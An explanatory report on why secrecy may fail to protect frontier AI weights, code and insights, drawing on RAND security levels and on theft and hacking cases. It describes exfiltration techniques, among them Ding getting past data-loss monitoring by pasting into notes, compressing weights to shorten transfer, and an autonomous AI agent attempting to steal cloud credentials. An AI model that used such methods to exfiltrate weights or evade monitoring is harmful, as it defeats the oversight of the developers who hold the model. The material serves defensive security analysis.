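# Why secrecy may fail to protect AI code: espionage, insider theft, coercion and the record of earlier protected technologies

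## What has to be kept secret in an AI system, and from whom

Some AI developers publish their models for anyone to download. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access to a model over the internet but keep the model itself inside the company, along with the programs and methods behind it. They do this partly for commercial reasons, since a leading model costs a great deal to make and very little to copy, and partly for safety. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company can enforce such safeguards while it runs the model on its own machines, but someone who steals a copy can run it unmonitored.

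Owners of AI systems that are powerful and dangerous to share face much the same problem that governments faced with nuclear weapons and ciphers: how to keep others from getting them. Whether they can do so depends on the part of the system, because the parts differ greatly in how hard they are to steal and in what a thief can do with them.

### Weights, source code and insights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy and the computers to run it can use the model. RAND (2024), the first of two reports on AI security from an American non-profit research organisation, concentrated on weights because they contain the result of everything the developer paid for. It gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only computing power to run the model, at an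 estimated cost of less than half a cent for about 750 words, and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network into which the numbers fit. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. These prices are old, but training a model still costs far more than running a stolen copy.

The size of a model's weights helps the defender. A leading model's weights already took up terabytes in 2024, and it is hard to move that much data out of a network without anyone noticing. Hardly anyone needs to read the weights, because researchers and customers mostly want the model's answers, which an interface can supply without exposing the weights. A company can therefore confine every copy to a few guarded servers. Some of the experts whom RAND consulted wanted to limit the number of people authorized to access the copies to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary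 or unworkable. But customers expect the model to be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate the machines that run it.

Source code, the human-readable programs that train, run and test a model, is far smaller than the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's second report, describes a complete custom training pipeline as tens of thousands of lines. At forty characters per line, fifty thousand lines take up two megabytes, which is about a millionth of a two-terabyte weight file and small enough to attach to an email. Engineers work on code all day, so it is also on their hard drives and in the tools they use to collaborate. A thief who gets the code without the weights has tested instructions for making a model, but must still pay to train one.

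An algorithmic insight is a technique or design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper. It may concern a model's design and main training, later refinements, or the cheapest way to run the finished product. The same insight often exists in several forms at once. A training method can be in the code, in an internal document and in the heads of the people who devised it, so a spy can copy the files, take the document or get one of those people to talk.

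Some insights are large engineering systems and therefore hard to steal, while others can be explained in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. An idea this simple could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

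A stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds from then on, while stolen weights provide only one model. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, made language models much easier to use. A rival that had learned of the method before publication would have had nothing to deploy immediately, but could have applied it to each later generation of its own models.

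That advantage is useful only to someone who already has computers, data and engineers, though a thief without them can sell the insight to a better-equipped buyer. People often cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of know-how substituting for hardware, because its models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training on roughly a tenth of the computing power. But know-how replaced only some of the hardware. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model, which excluded earlier research and experiments, while outside analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

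Weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so a company that loses its weights may also lose part of its know-how. But someone who knows every method still has to train a model.

### Access control and lead time

Access control is any rule or mechanism that determines who may read, copy or run something, such as a password, a locked server room, or a program that passes questions to a model without releasing its weights. An attacker can break the mechanism or bypass it by finding a poorly guarded copy. Access control also gives little protection against an insider, a person with legitimate access who passes protected material to someone not entitled to it. The owner can reduce that danger for weights by admitting very few people, but is less able to restrict access to code and insights because engineers need them to do their work.

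Secrecy that eventually fails can still be worthwhile, because it gives the holder of a secret lead time, the period in which they stay ahead of those who lack it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss this as the "shelf life" of an insight. Besides theft, they describe two ways it can end. The technique may become obsolete as the field advances, or somebody else may discover it independently. Some techniques keep their owner ahead for only weeks, and others might do so for years.

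About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance. If a company found a technique that halved its computing needs, perfect secrecy would give it a lead of about eight months, because rivals improving at the average rate would reach the same efficiency by then without stealing anything. This is a rough estimate based on an average for the whole field, and a single technique might be much easier or harder to match.

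Whether eight months is long enough depends on what the owner wants the time for. In an example from December 2026, the dangerous secret was a discovery by AI companies rather than a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed findings by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to cryptographic systems. Eight technology companies urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of encryption methods, as soon as possible. Keeping such findings secret matters most until users of the old methods have switched. It still has some value afterwards, because the agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and switching does not protect messages they have already copied.

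Model weights can lose their secrecy abruptly. By 2024, the weights of a model that ranked among the best at the time had leaked at least once, perhaps twice. RAND describes such a leak as irreversible. The owner has no way to know how many copies exist, and so cannot be sure of recovering them all.

### Five grades of attacker and five of defence

How long a secret lasts also depends on who is trying to get it. RAND sorts attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them. Each grade includes the abilities of the grades below it.

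| Grade | Typical source of the attack | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
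| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and industrial spies; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; for insiders, fewer resources but real access |
| OC4 | Many foreign intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
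| OC5 | The highest priorities of the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

These grades rank operations, so one government can appear in more than one row. The leading states can each carry out more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. An AI company therefore has to consider both whether a foreign intelligence service is interested in it and how high a priority it is for that service.

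The budgets cover spending on the particular operation, and a state that has already built its tools and networks can attack one more company for much less than those tools cost to develop. OC3 includes both a disgruntled senior researcher with no budget and a ten-person criminal team, because RAND judged that a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. RAND mostly considers foreign states working by stealth, but it warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets at home.

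Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five grades of attacker. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can probably stop most opportunistic professionals. A system at SL3 can probably also stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by the leading state institutions. Each level requires more expensive and disruptive measures than the one below it.

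RAND defines each of the first four levels as a system that "can likely thwart" the attackers in question. Its definition of SL5 is weaker. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable institutions, which means only that a reasonable person might predict it would stop most of them. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at that time.

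At SL4, too, stopping "most" operations may not be enough, because a leading state can run many of that grade. A defence with a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of ten independent attempts has only about a 60 per cent chance of stopping all ten.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to algorithmic insights, calling the levels insight security levels. A company might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. Faisal cites a *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 for weights. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

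### How RAND arrived at the scales

The scales are based on structured expert judgment, and nobody has checked them against a record of attacks on AI companies. For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, six national security officials, six people from the wider security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers, and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers listed 38 methods of attack. They included a method if they could find a real case of its use or if enough experts vouched for it. They then asked how feasible each method was for each grade of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5.

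Most of the experts commented on fewer than half the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore what the report calls a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not an arithmetic average. The scores then guided the security levels. If an attack method scored above 1 for OC3 but not for OC2, the countermeasure went into SL3, subject to further rounds of comment.

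Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attacker grades and, in May 2025, asked 20 workshop participants for new judgments on insights. Ten met in San Francisco and ten contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts at more length. The group knew a good deal about security and less about AI research, in which only one participant had expertise. That balance is sensible for judging how thieves operate but would be poor for judging which insights are worth stealing, a decision the report leaves to the companies.

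Experts agreed most about weak attackers and basic defences. Their views on SL4 and SL5 in 2024 ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Better data might have narrowed the gap, but many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of publicly known break-ins would therefore understate what states can do. The estimates for the lower levels deserve more trust than those for the upper levels, which matter most for a system that a government badly wants.

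Both reports show broad agreement about the danger from insiders. The 2026 participants ranked human intelligence above every other category of threat. Human intelligence means obtaining secrets through people, by recruitment, bribery, planted employees, extortion or conversation. The participants rated these methods highly feasible for attackers at every skill level, including amateurs.

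## Theft by employees, for rivals and for foreign states

An employee who steals from an AI company already has a network account and a reason to open the files, both of which an outside attacker would have to work for. Whoever the theft is for, the employee usually copies the material, moves the copy somewhere the employer does not control, and then uses it or hands it to someone else. The employer may notice the theft at any of these steps or may never notice it.

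The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, shows these steps in unusual detail because it went through a full trial and most of the steps have known dates.

### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

Google hired Ding in May 2019. He worked on software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which many companies train their models, run efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him access to confidential documents about the hardware and the programs that manage it. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google guarded against theft by logging file transfers, monitoring data leaving its network and limiting network access for staff travelling to China. Its systems also raised an alert if someone's badge and network connection appeared in different places.

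Ding got past all this with a note-taking program. From 21 May 2022 he copied material from internal documents into Apple Notes on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. A Google security manager testified that the cutting and pasting removed the information identifying Google as the author, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Without that information, software that looks for a company's documents has much less to identify them by.

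Ding kept uploading files until spring 2023. Prosecutors first spoke of more than 500 files, but Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's later total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The charges at trial concerned 105 of them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, these covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The documents described infrastructure for training models and contained no model weights.

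About three weeks after Ding's first upload, a young Chinese company called Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month. He spent five months in China that winter and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu while Google still employed him. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. The Wire China describes a slide for investors in which he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms on the scale he proposed. Prosecutors argued that Ding uploaded more documents when investors wanted more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

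Google's monitoring eventually detected a later upload, when Ding moved more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. A company investigator questioned him six days later. Ding said that he wanted evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving, and he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy. He did not mention the hundreds of files in the first account, and Google did not find them. By the end of the month he had downloaded the stolen material to his own computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned.

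Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing five weeks earlier. This prompted Google to review his network activity, which is when it discovered the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance on days when he was in China. The FBI carried out its first search on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

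Google found the main theft just over nineteen months after Ding's first upload and nearly eight months after the last in that series. The evidence had been in the company's records, but nobody had looked there. If Ding had not appeared on stage at the conference, he might well have boarded the plane before anyone checked them. Nineteen months would have been ample time for a thief who could use such material.

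### What survived of the conviction

On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict Ding on all fourteen counts. Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets, one for each category of document. The other seven, for economic espionage, concerned the same documents but also required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government.

His lawyers argued that much of the material did not legally qualify as a trade secret because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect it. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports their argument that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google's confidentiality labels made little sense. The jury was not persuaded, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the indictment, which described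 access to the trade secrets as restricted to staff whose work related to them. If the defence was even roughly right, Google had strong protections against outsiders but left many of the documents open to a very large number of insiders.

The espionage counts failed because of timing. At a hearing in June, Judge Vince Chhabria pointed out that the government's evidence of a plan to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September and October 2023, months after the main uploads had ended. He called it a "real stretch" to infer the same intention in the spring. On 20 August he threw out all seven espionage counts and let the seven theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He described the theft in his ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal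 After IP Theft Trial*.

Only half the counts remained when Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026 to one day less than a year in prison. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. The sentence also included two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) notes that the defence relied on the judge's earlier finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his company going.

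Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four Chinese investment entities, and Beijing objected. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists all five.

Ding succeeded in accessing, copying and removing 14,000 pages of material from Google. The theft came to nothing because he apparently lacked the money, engineers and competence to use the material, and Google had no control over any of that. An established company or a state laboratory would have been much better placed to use the same pages, so the light sentence does not show that little was at stake. The case also does not prove that China steals American AI secrets, because the court's findings did not go that far.

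### Staff who take code to a competitor

The recipient is sometimes an established company. Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. According to Waymo, he downloaded about 14,000 files in December 2015. He left in January 2016 to start a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought that summer. Waymo sued Uber, which settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts and in August 2020 was sentenced to 18 months in prison, fined $95,000 and ordered to pay $756,499 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

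Developers of language models have begun to bring similar suits. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. It alleged that Li had sold about $7 million of company stock, copied confidential material about its Grok models and accepted a job at OpenAI. Within days Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there, but her order did not decide whether he had taken the material.

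A temporary ban of this kind can preserve some of the lead a secret gives its owner, because it keeps the person away from the work while the information is fresh. Getting a remedy from the new employer is harder, because a company can see who has joined a rival but can rarely see what they do there. xAI also sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging a wider campaign to poach its staff and their knowledge. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026, with permission to amend it, because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the thefts or that the new recruits used stolen secrets in their jobs.

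Former employees can take secrets to a rival even if they take no files. A researcher who has spent two years on a training system remembers which experiments failed, and that knowledge can save a new employer months of computing. Employees may legally take their general skills to a new job but not trade secrets, and the two are hard to separate in someone's memory. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff on paid leave for up to a year. After a year, much of what they know would be out of date, but the company has to pay skilled people while they do no work.

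### Planted employees and paid ones

Ding, Levandowski and Li all joined their companies under their real names. North Korea has placed thousands of remote technology workers in foreign companies under false or stolen identities, mainly to earn wages for the government. Helpers in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them running, so that the workers appear to be logging in from American homes.

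KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' staff in security, hired one of these workers in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. The check found nothing because the applicant had used another person's real identity, with an altered stock picture as the photograph. In a case closer to AI secrets, American prosecutors said in June 2025 that a worker in such a scheme had accessed export-controlled files from January to April 2024 at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

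The main aim of these schemes seems to have been to earn salaries, although some workers later extorted their employers. A government that wanted a particular company's training methods would have to place someone on the right team, and frontier research posts attract more scrutiny than ordinary remote programming jobs. But the worker would only need to be good at the job, as several of those exposed were.

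An outsider can pay an existing employee to steal secrets instead of getting an agent hired. Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for governments. Over about three years he sold at least eight of its secret tools to a Russian broker, Operation Zero, which promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. He had received about $1.3 million when the scheme ended. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison, and the State Department imposed sanctions on the broker, its owner and an affiliated company. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies these sanctions as the first use of the law that Washington later applied to Zhisuan.

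Williams's case is probably a better guide than Ding's to what a serious buyer can obtain. Williams sold compact pieces of software, and AI source code is similarly compact. Williams was senior enough to reach the software without raising suspicion, and the customer knew what to do with it. The payments were also much smaller than the $10 million that RAND allows for a single OC4 operation.

### Ideas that leave in conversation

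Each of these thefts involved files, or at least access to them, but a short idea can get out without them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it declined to publish the model's size or architecture, citing competition and safety. Three months later George Hotz, a well-known programmer who did not work there, said on a podcast that GPT-4 combined eight networks of 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, then a senior engineer at Meta, responded that he might have heard the same, and that people were sharing such information but didn't want to say it out loud.

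OpenAI did not confirm the figures, and nobody has established where the rumour began. Researchers had already published the general technique, known as a mixture of experts, in which the model uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. If the rumour was right, one sentence was enough to tell a rival that OpenAI had made the technique work at that scale, which is a good reason to spend money on trying it.

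This helps to explain why the experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked human intelligence gathering first among the threats to algorithmic insights. Many employees have to understand an insight in order to apply it, and any of them can explain it to someone else. Data-loss alarms do not detect conversations, and the person asking needs no hacking skill, only a plausible reason to discuss the work. The employee may not realise that they have revealed anything sensitive, which is why the report counts conference presentations and ordinary socialising among the major risks.

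The ranking, however, is based on yes-or-no judgements of whether each method was feasible, which the researchers pooled and converted to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that most of the experts thought a method could work. It does not measure how often the method succeeds, or how much a spy learns when it does. Conversation is a poor way to steal a whole training pipeline, and someone who picks up a good idea this way may also pick up wrong ones.

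### Weights passed on by people allowed to have them

Model weights are too large to pass on in conversation, but they can leak without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The source was apparently a person with approved access. Copies spread quickly, and programmers soon had versions running on laptops.

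In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and others noticed how closely its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older model. Mistral had put a watermark in it, which can help an owner trace a copy but doesn't stop anyone who has the file from running it.

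Both leaks are weak evidence about how well a company can guard weights that it never hands out. Meta had chosen to distribute LLaMA, and it published the next version's weights that July. Better models have long since replaced both leaked models. The leaks are more relevant to plans where weights leave the developer's machines, for instance so that a customer or government agency can run a model on its own premises. The developer then also has to trust the recipient's staff, whom it did not hire and cannot watch.

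### Whether vetting and monitoring catch insiders

Companies can reasonably reply that they vet the people they hire and monitor their networks, and that the thieves in these cases got caught, some of them by these measures. KnowBe4's new employee began loading malicious software as soon as the company laptop was running, and the security team cut the machine off within about half an hour. The company said it lost no data. xAI said it discovered Li's copying within weeks.

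Background checks did much less. KnowBe4's check approved a stolen identity. Ding began copying files three years after Google hired him in 2019, so no check at hiring could have found the theft. Vetting throughout his employment might have found his long stay in China or his post at Rongshu, but it would have meant looking into the private lives of many employees who had done nothing wrong. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists vetting for access to sensitive AI capabilities among the measures that experts want to see developed, but not among the ten that those experts scored as most important.

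Luck has also played a large part in detection. Waymo became suspicious of Uber a year after Levandowski's downloads, when a supplier mistakenly copied a Waymo employee on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board. Google's discovery depended on news of a conference in Beijing. These are only the cases that came to light. A careful thief who never pitches to investors, or a researcher who merely answers a friend's questions, would leave no court record. Nobody knows how many such people there are, so convictions cannot show the share of insider thefts that monitoring catches.

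In most of these cases the theft was discovered after the copying. Late discovery is still useful if the thief has not yet delivered anything, as seems to have been true of Ding, and the prospect of prison may deter others. It is less useful when someone has already explained an insight to a competitor. The earliest warning in any comparable case came from an employee at Tesla's Nevada factory. In 2020 a Russian man offered the employee up to $1 million to install malicious software on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and the attack never took place.

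A company can also limit what each employee is able to steal through compartmentalisation, which divides knowledge so that no one person holds all of it. AI coding assistants can undo this without anyone intending it. An assistant is most helpful when it can search the whole codebase, but if it searches with its own permissions instead of the user's, it can give an engineer a clear summary of a project whose files they aren't allowed to open. Because the engineer never opened those files, a log of opened files will look normal. To prevent this, the company has to apply each employee's access limits to the assistant's searches as well, which will sometimes make its answers worse.

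## Break-ins by hackers and intelligence services

A hacker outside the company has to gain the kind of access an employee already has, find the valuable material, and get a copy out before anyone notices. The defender has a chance to stop the attack at each step.

### How an intrusion proceeds

A hacker first needs a foothold, which can be any account or machine inside the network. People often give hackers one by accident. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, describes a China-aligned group that impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal the logins of AI policy experts. Hackers also collect passwords and digital keys in bulk and find out later what these unlock. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes a recent campaign that took more than 50,000 passwords and keys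 from over 400 organisations, including Harvard University and the Japanese investment firm SoftBank.

The first account rarely gives access to anything valuable, so the hacker looks for wider permissions, perhaps by finding an administrator's password on the machine or exploiting a flaw in its software. The hacker then uses those permissions to move from machine to machine until reaching one with access to the asset. The last step is exfiltration, moving the stolen data out of the owner's systems, usually disguised as ordinary traffic.

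Microsoft has published an unusually detailed account of one such intrusion. In late November 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service tried common passwords on Microsoft accounts until they got into an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity. Through that account they reached an old test application with broad permissions in Microsoft's corporate network, and used the application to give themselves access to staff email. They read the mail of senior executives and of security and legal staff, and copied some of it. Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after they got in. In March it disclosed that they had used passwords and keys from the stolen mail to get into some of its source code repositories.

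The test account was worthless in itself, and probably nobody would have listed it among the things Microsoft most needed to protect. The hackers kept making progress after Microsoft found them because they had already copied what they needed for the next attempt.

Defenders rely on the time between the steps of a break-in to notice it, and AI may be shortening that time. Google has found Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI to spread through networks and analyse stolen information, according to *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In December 2026 the AI search company Perplexity said it had blocked an autonomous AI agent that was trying to steal its cloud credentials. Related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies, according to *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The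 Hacker News, 2026).

### What an intelligence service can add

An intelligence service follows the same steps with better resources. It can keep a stock of software flaws that the software's maker does not know about. No patch exists for these flaws, so even a company that installs every update immediately is exposed. Each time the service uses a flaw, it risks revealing it and being unable to use it against other targets, so it has reason to save the best flaws for targets it badly wants.

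An intelligence service can also attack a company through its suppliers. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a program from the American company SolarWinds that organisations use to manage their networks. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, following the standard advice to keep software up to date. The hackers then broke into about a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies. The tainted updates went out from March, and nobody raised the alarm until December, when the security company FireEye investigated a theft of its own hacking tools.

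Intelligence services can tamper with equipment before it arrives. Documents that Edward Snowden took from the US National Security Agency (NSA) describe its staff intercepting shipments of network hardware, installing surveillance devices, resealing the boxes and sending them on. Spies also travel to the target. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked a car containing Wi-Fi interception equipment beside the headquarters of the international chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague.

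AI companies now take the risk of spying in their offices seriously. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, OpenAI has put "tented spaces" and turnstiles in parts of its offices, and Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter. But one person with a reason to be in a room can hide a microphone there. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recorder in a conference room (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

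Intelligence services can also wait longer than most criminals, who have to turn a break-in into money. A government can pay hackers to keep hidden access to a network in case it becomes useful. US agencies said in February 2024 that Chinese hackers had kept access to some critical infrastructure in the United States for at least five years.

### Whether strong defenders hold

A company with plenty of money, skill and determination may still fail to keep such attackers out, as several of the best-defended organisations in the world have.

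Hackers working from China broke into Google in December 2009, when it was already one of the most capable technology companies. The *New York Times* later reported that an employee in China had clicked a link in an instant message, which opened a page that exploited a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. From that computer, the hackers reached the machines of developers at headquarters and then a source code repository. They took code for the system that handled passwords across Google's services, in a raid that lasted less than two days. Google discovered the attack in mid-December, within about two weeks, but after the code had been taken.

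The same campaign targeted at least twenty other companies. The security firm McAfee investigated it and found that companies had guarded their code repositories lightly because hardly anyone had expected attacks on them. Google later rebuilt its internal network so that a machine was no longer trusted just because it was inside the office.

Unlike the Google hackers, who were skilled and probably worked for a government, Lapsus$ was a loose group that included teenagers. It broke into Nvidia and Microsoft in early 2022. Its members phoned help desks pretending to be staff, took over people's phone numbers, bought stolen passwords and offered employees money for access. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, discovered its intrusion on 23 February. The group claimed to have spent about a week inside and taken a terabyte of data, and it published some of Nvidia's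 source code. A London jury found in 2023 that two British teenagers had taken part.

At Microsoft, Lapsus$ used one employee's account to copy source code for products including the Bing search engine, then posted 37 gigabytes of it. Microsoft was already investigating the account when the group publicly boasted about the theft, and it cut the hackers off partway through. Microsoft said it does not rely on the secrecy of its code for security. That policy makes sense for a search engine, which is still hard to attack or compete with after outsiders have read part of its code. It would do little to protect an AI company whose code contains a training method that its rivals lack.

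Classified networks have not been safe either. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's tools for breaking into computers. Nobody has publicly established how it got them. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, so the theft may have happened about three years earlier. In April 2017 the group released a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, and within a month other hackers had built it into WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers in about 150 countries. While looking for the source of the leak, investigators found that an NSA contractor, Harold Martin, had been taking secret material home for about twenty years. They seized around 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified. Prosecutors never accused Martin of passing any of it on.

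In April 2016, Joshua Schulte, a programmer in the CIA unit that wrote the agency's hacking tools, stole the collection by copying backups of the unit's files. The agency learned of the theft eleven months later, when WikiLeaks started publishing the material. An internal review estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, a range so wide that the agency clearly could not work out what had been taken. The review found that staff shared administrator passwords, that there were no effective controls on removable drives, and that most of the sensitive tools were not compartmentalised. If a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, the review added, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

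The Schulte case suggests that an organisation can understand attacks and still defend itself badly. The people in his unit broke into other networks for a living, but they left their own tools poorly protected because strict controls would have slowed their work. Schulte was an insider, so the case is not evidence about hackers.

Unlike these organisations, Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz relied on isolation from the internet to protect the computers controlling its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The attackers, by most accounts the United States and Israel, got a program called Stuxnet into the plant on USB drives, probably carried by contractors who did not know about it. Stuxnet used four previously unknown flaws in Windows. When it reached the right equipment, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Iran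 replaced about a thousand centrifuges. An earlier version was circulating by 2007, and the main wave of infections began in June 2009, but the program was discovered only in June 2010, when a small Belarusian antivirus company examined a customer's malfunctioning computer.

Stuxnet was sabotage, however, and did not need to bring anything out. Isolation defends better against theft than against sabotage, because a program that crosses the gap on a USB drive still has no connection through which to send out terabytes of weights. Someone with access to the room would have to carry them out, which is physically easy because a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

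These cases are famous because the defences failed, so they cannot show how often strong defenders lose. But wealth, expertise, classification and isolation have each failed to protect secrets at least once. In most of the cases, the thieves took code or tools that many employees needed for their work. A weight file held on only a few servers would be harder to steal.

### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

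The size of the weights makes them harder to steal. At 10 megabytes a second, which is slower than many home internet connections, copying a terabyte takes about 28 hours. If the owner allows only one gigabyte a day to leave the servers that hold the weights, it takes 1,000 days. The thief can shorten this by compressing the file first.

| Material | Size | At 10 megabytes a second | At one gigabyte a day |
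|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, uncompressed | 1 terabyte | 28 hours | 1,000 days |
| Weights, compressed sixteenfold | 62.5 gigabytes | 1 hour 44 minutes | 62 days |
| Weights, compressed a hundredfold | 10 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 10 days |
| Source code for a training pipeline | 2 megabytes | Under a second | 3 minutes |

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues found that a thief could shrink a model's weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. Companies already compress models about fourfold to run them cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work at once. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later, using far less computing power than training a new model would take. The researchers estimate that this compression could cut the time for a theft from months to days.

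The longer a transfer takes, the more likely the thief is to be discovered. Brown and colleagues use a simple model with a constant daily chance of discovery, *p*, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1 per cent, a 1,000-day transfer has about one chance in 23,000 of finishing unnoticed. Compression by a factor of 16 shortens the transfer to 62 days and raises the chance to slightly better than even. A ten-day transfer succeeds nine times in ten. These figures assume that the defender does not become more alert as the transfer goes on.

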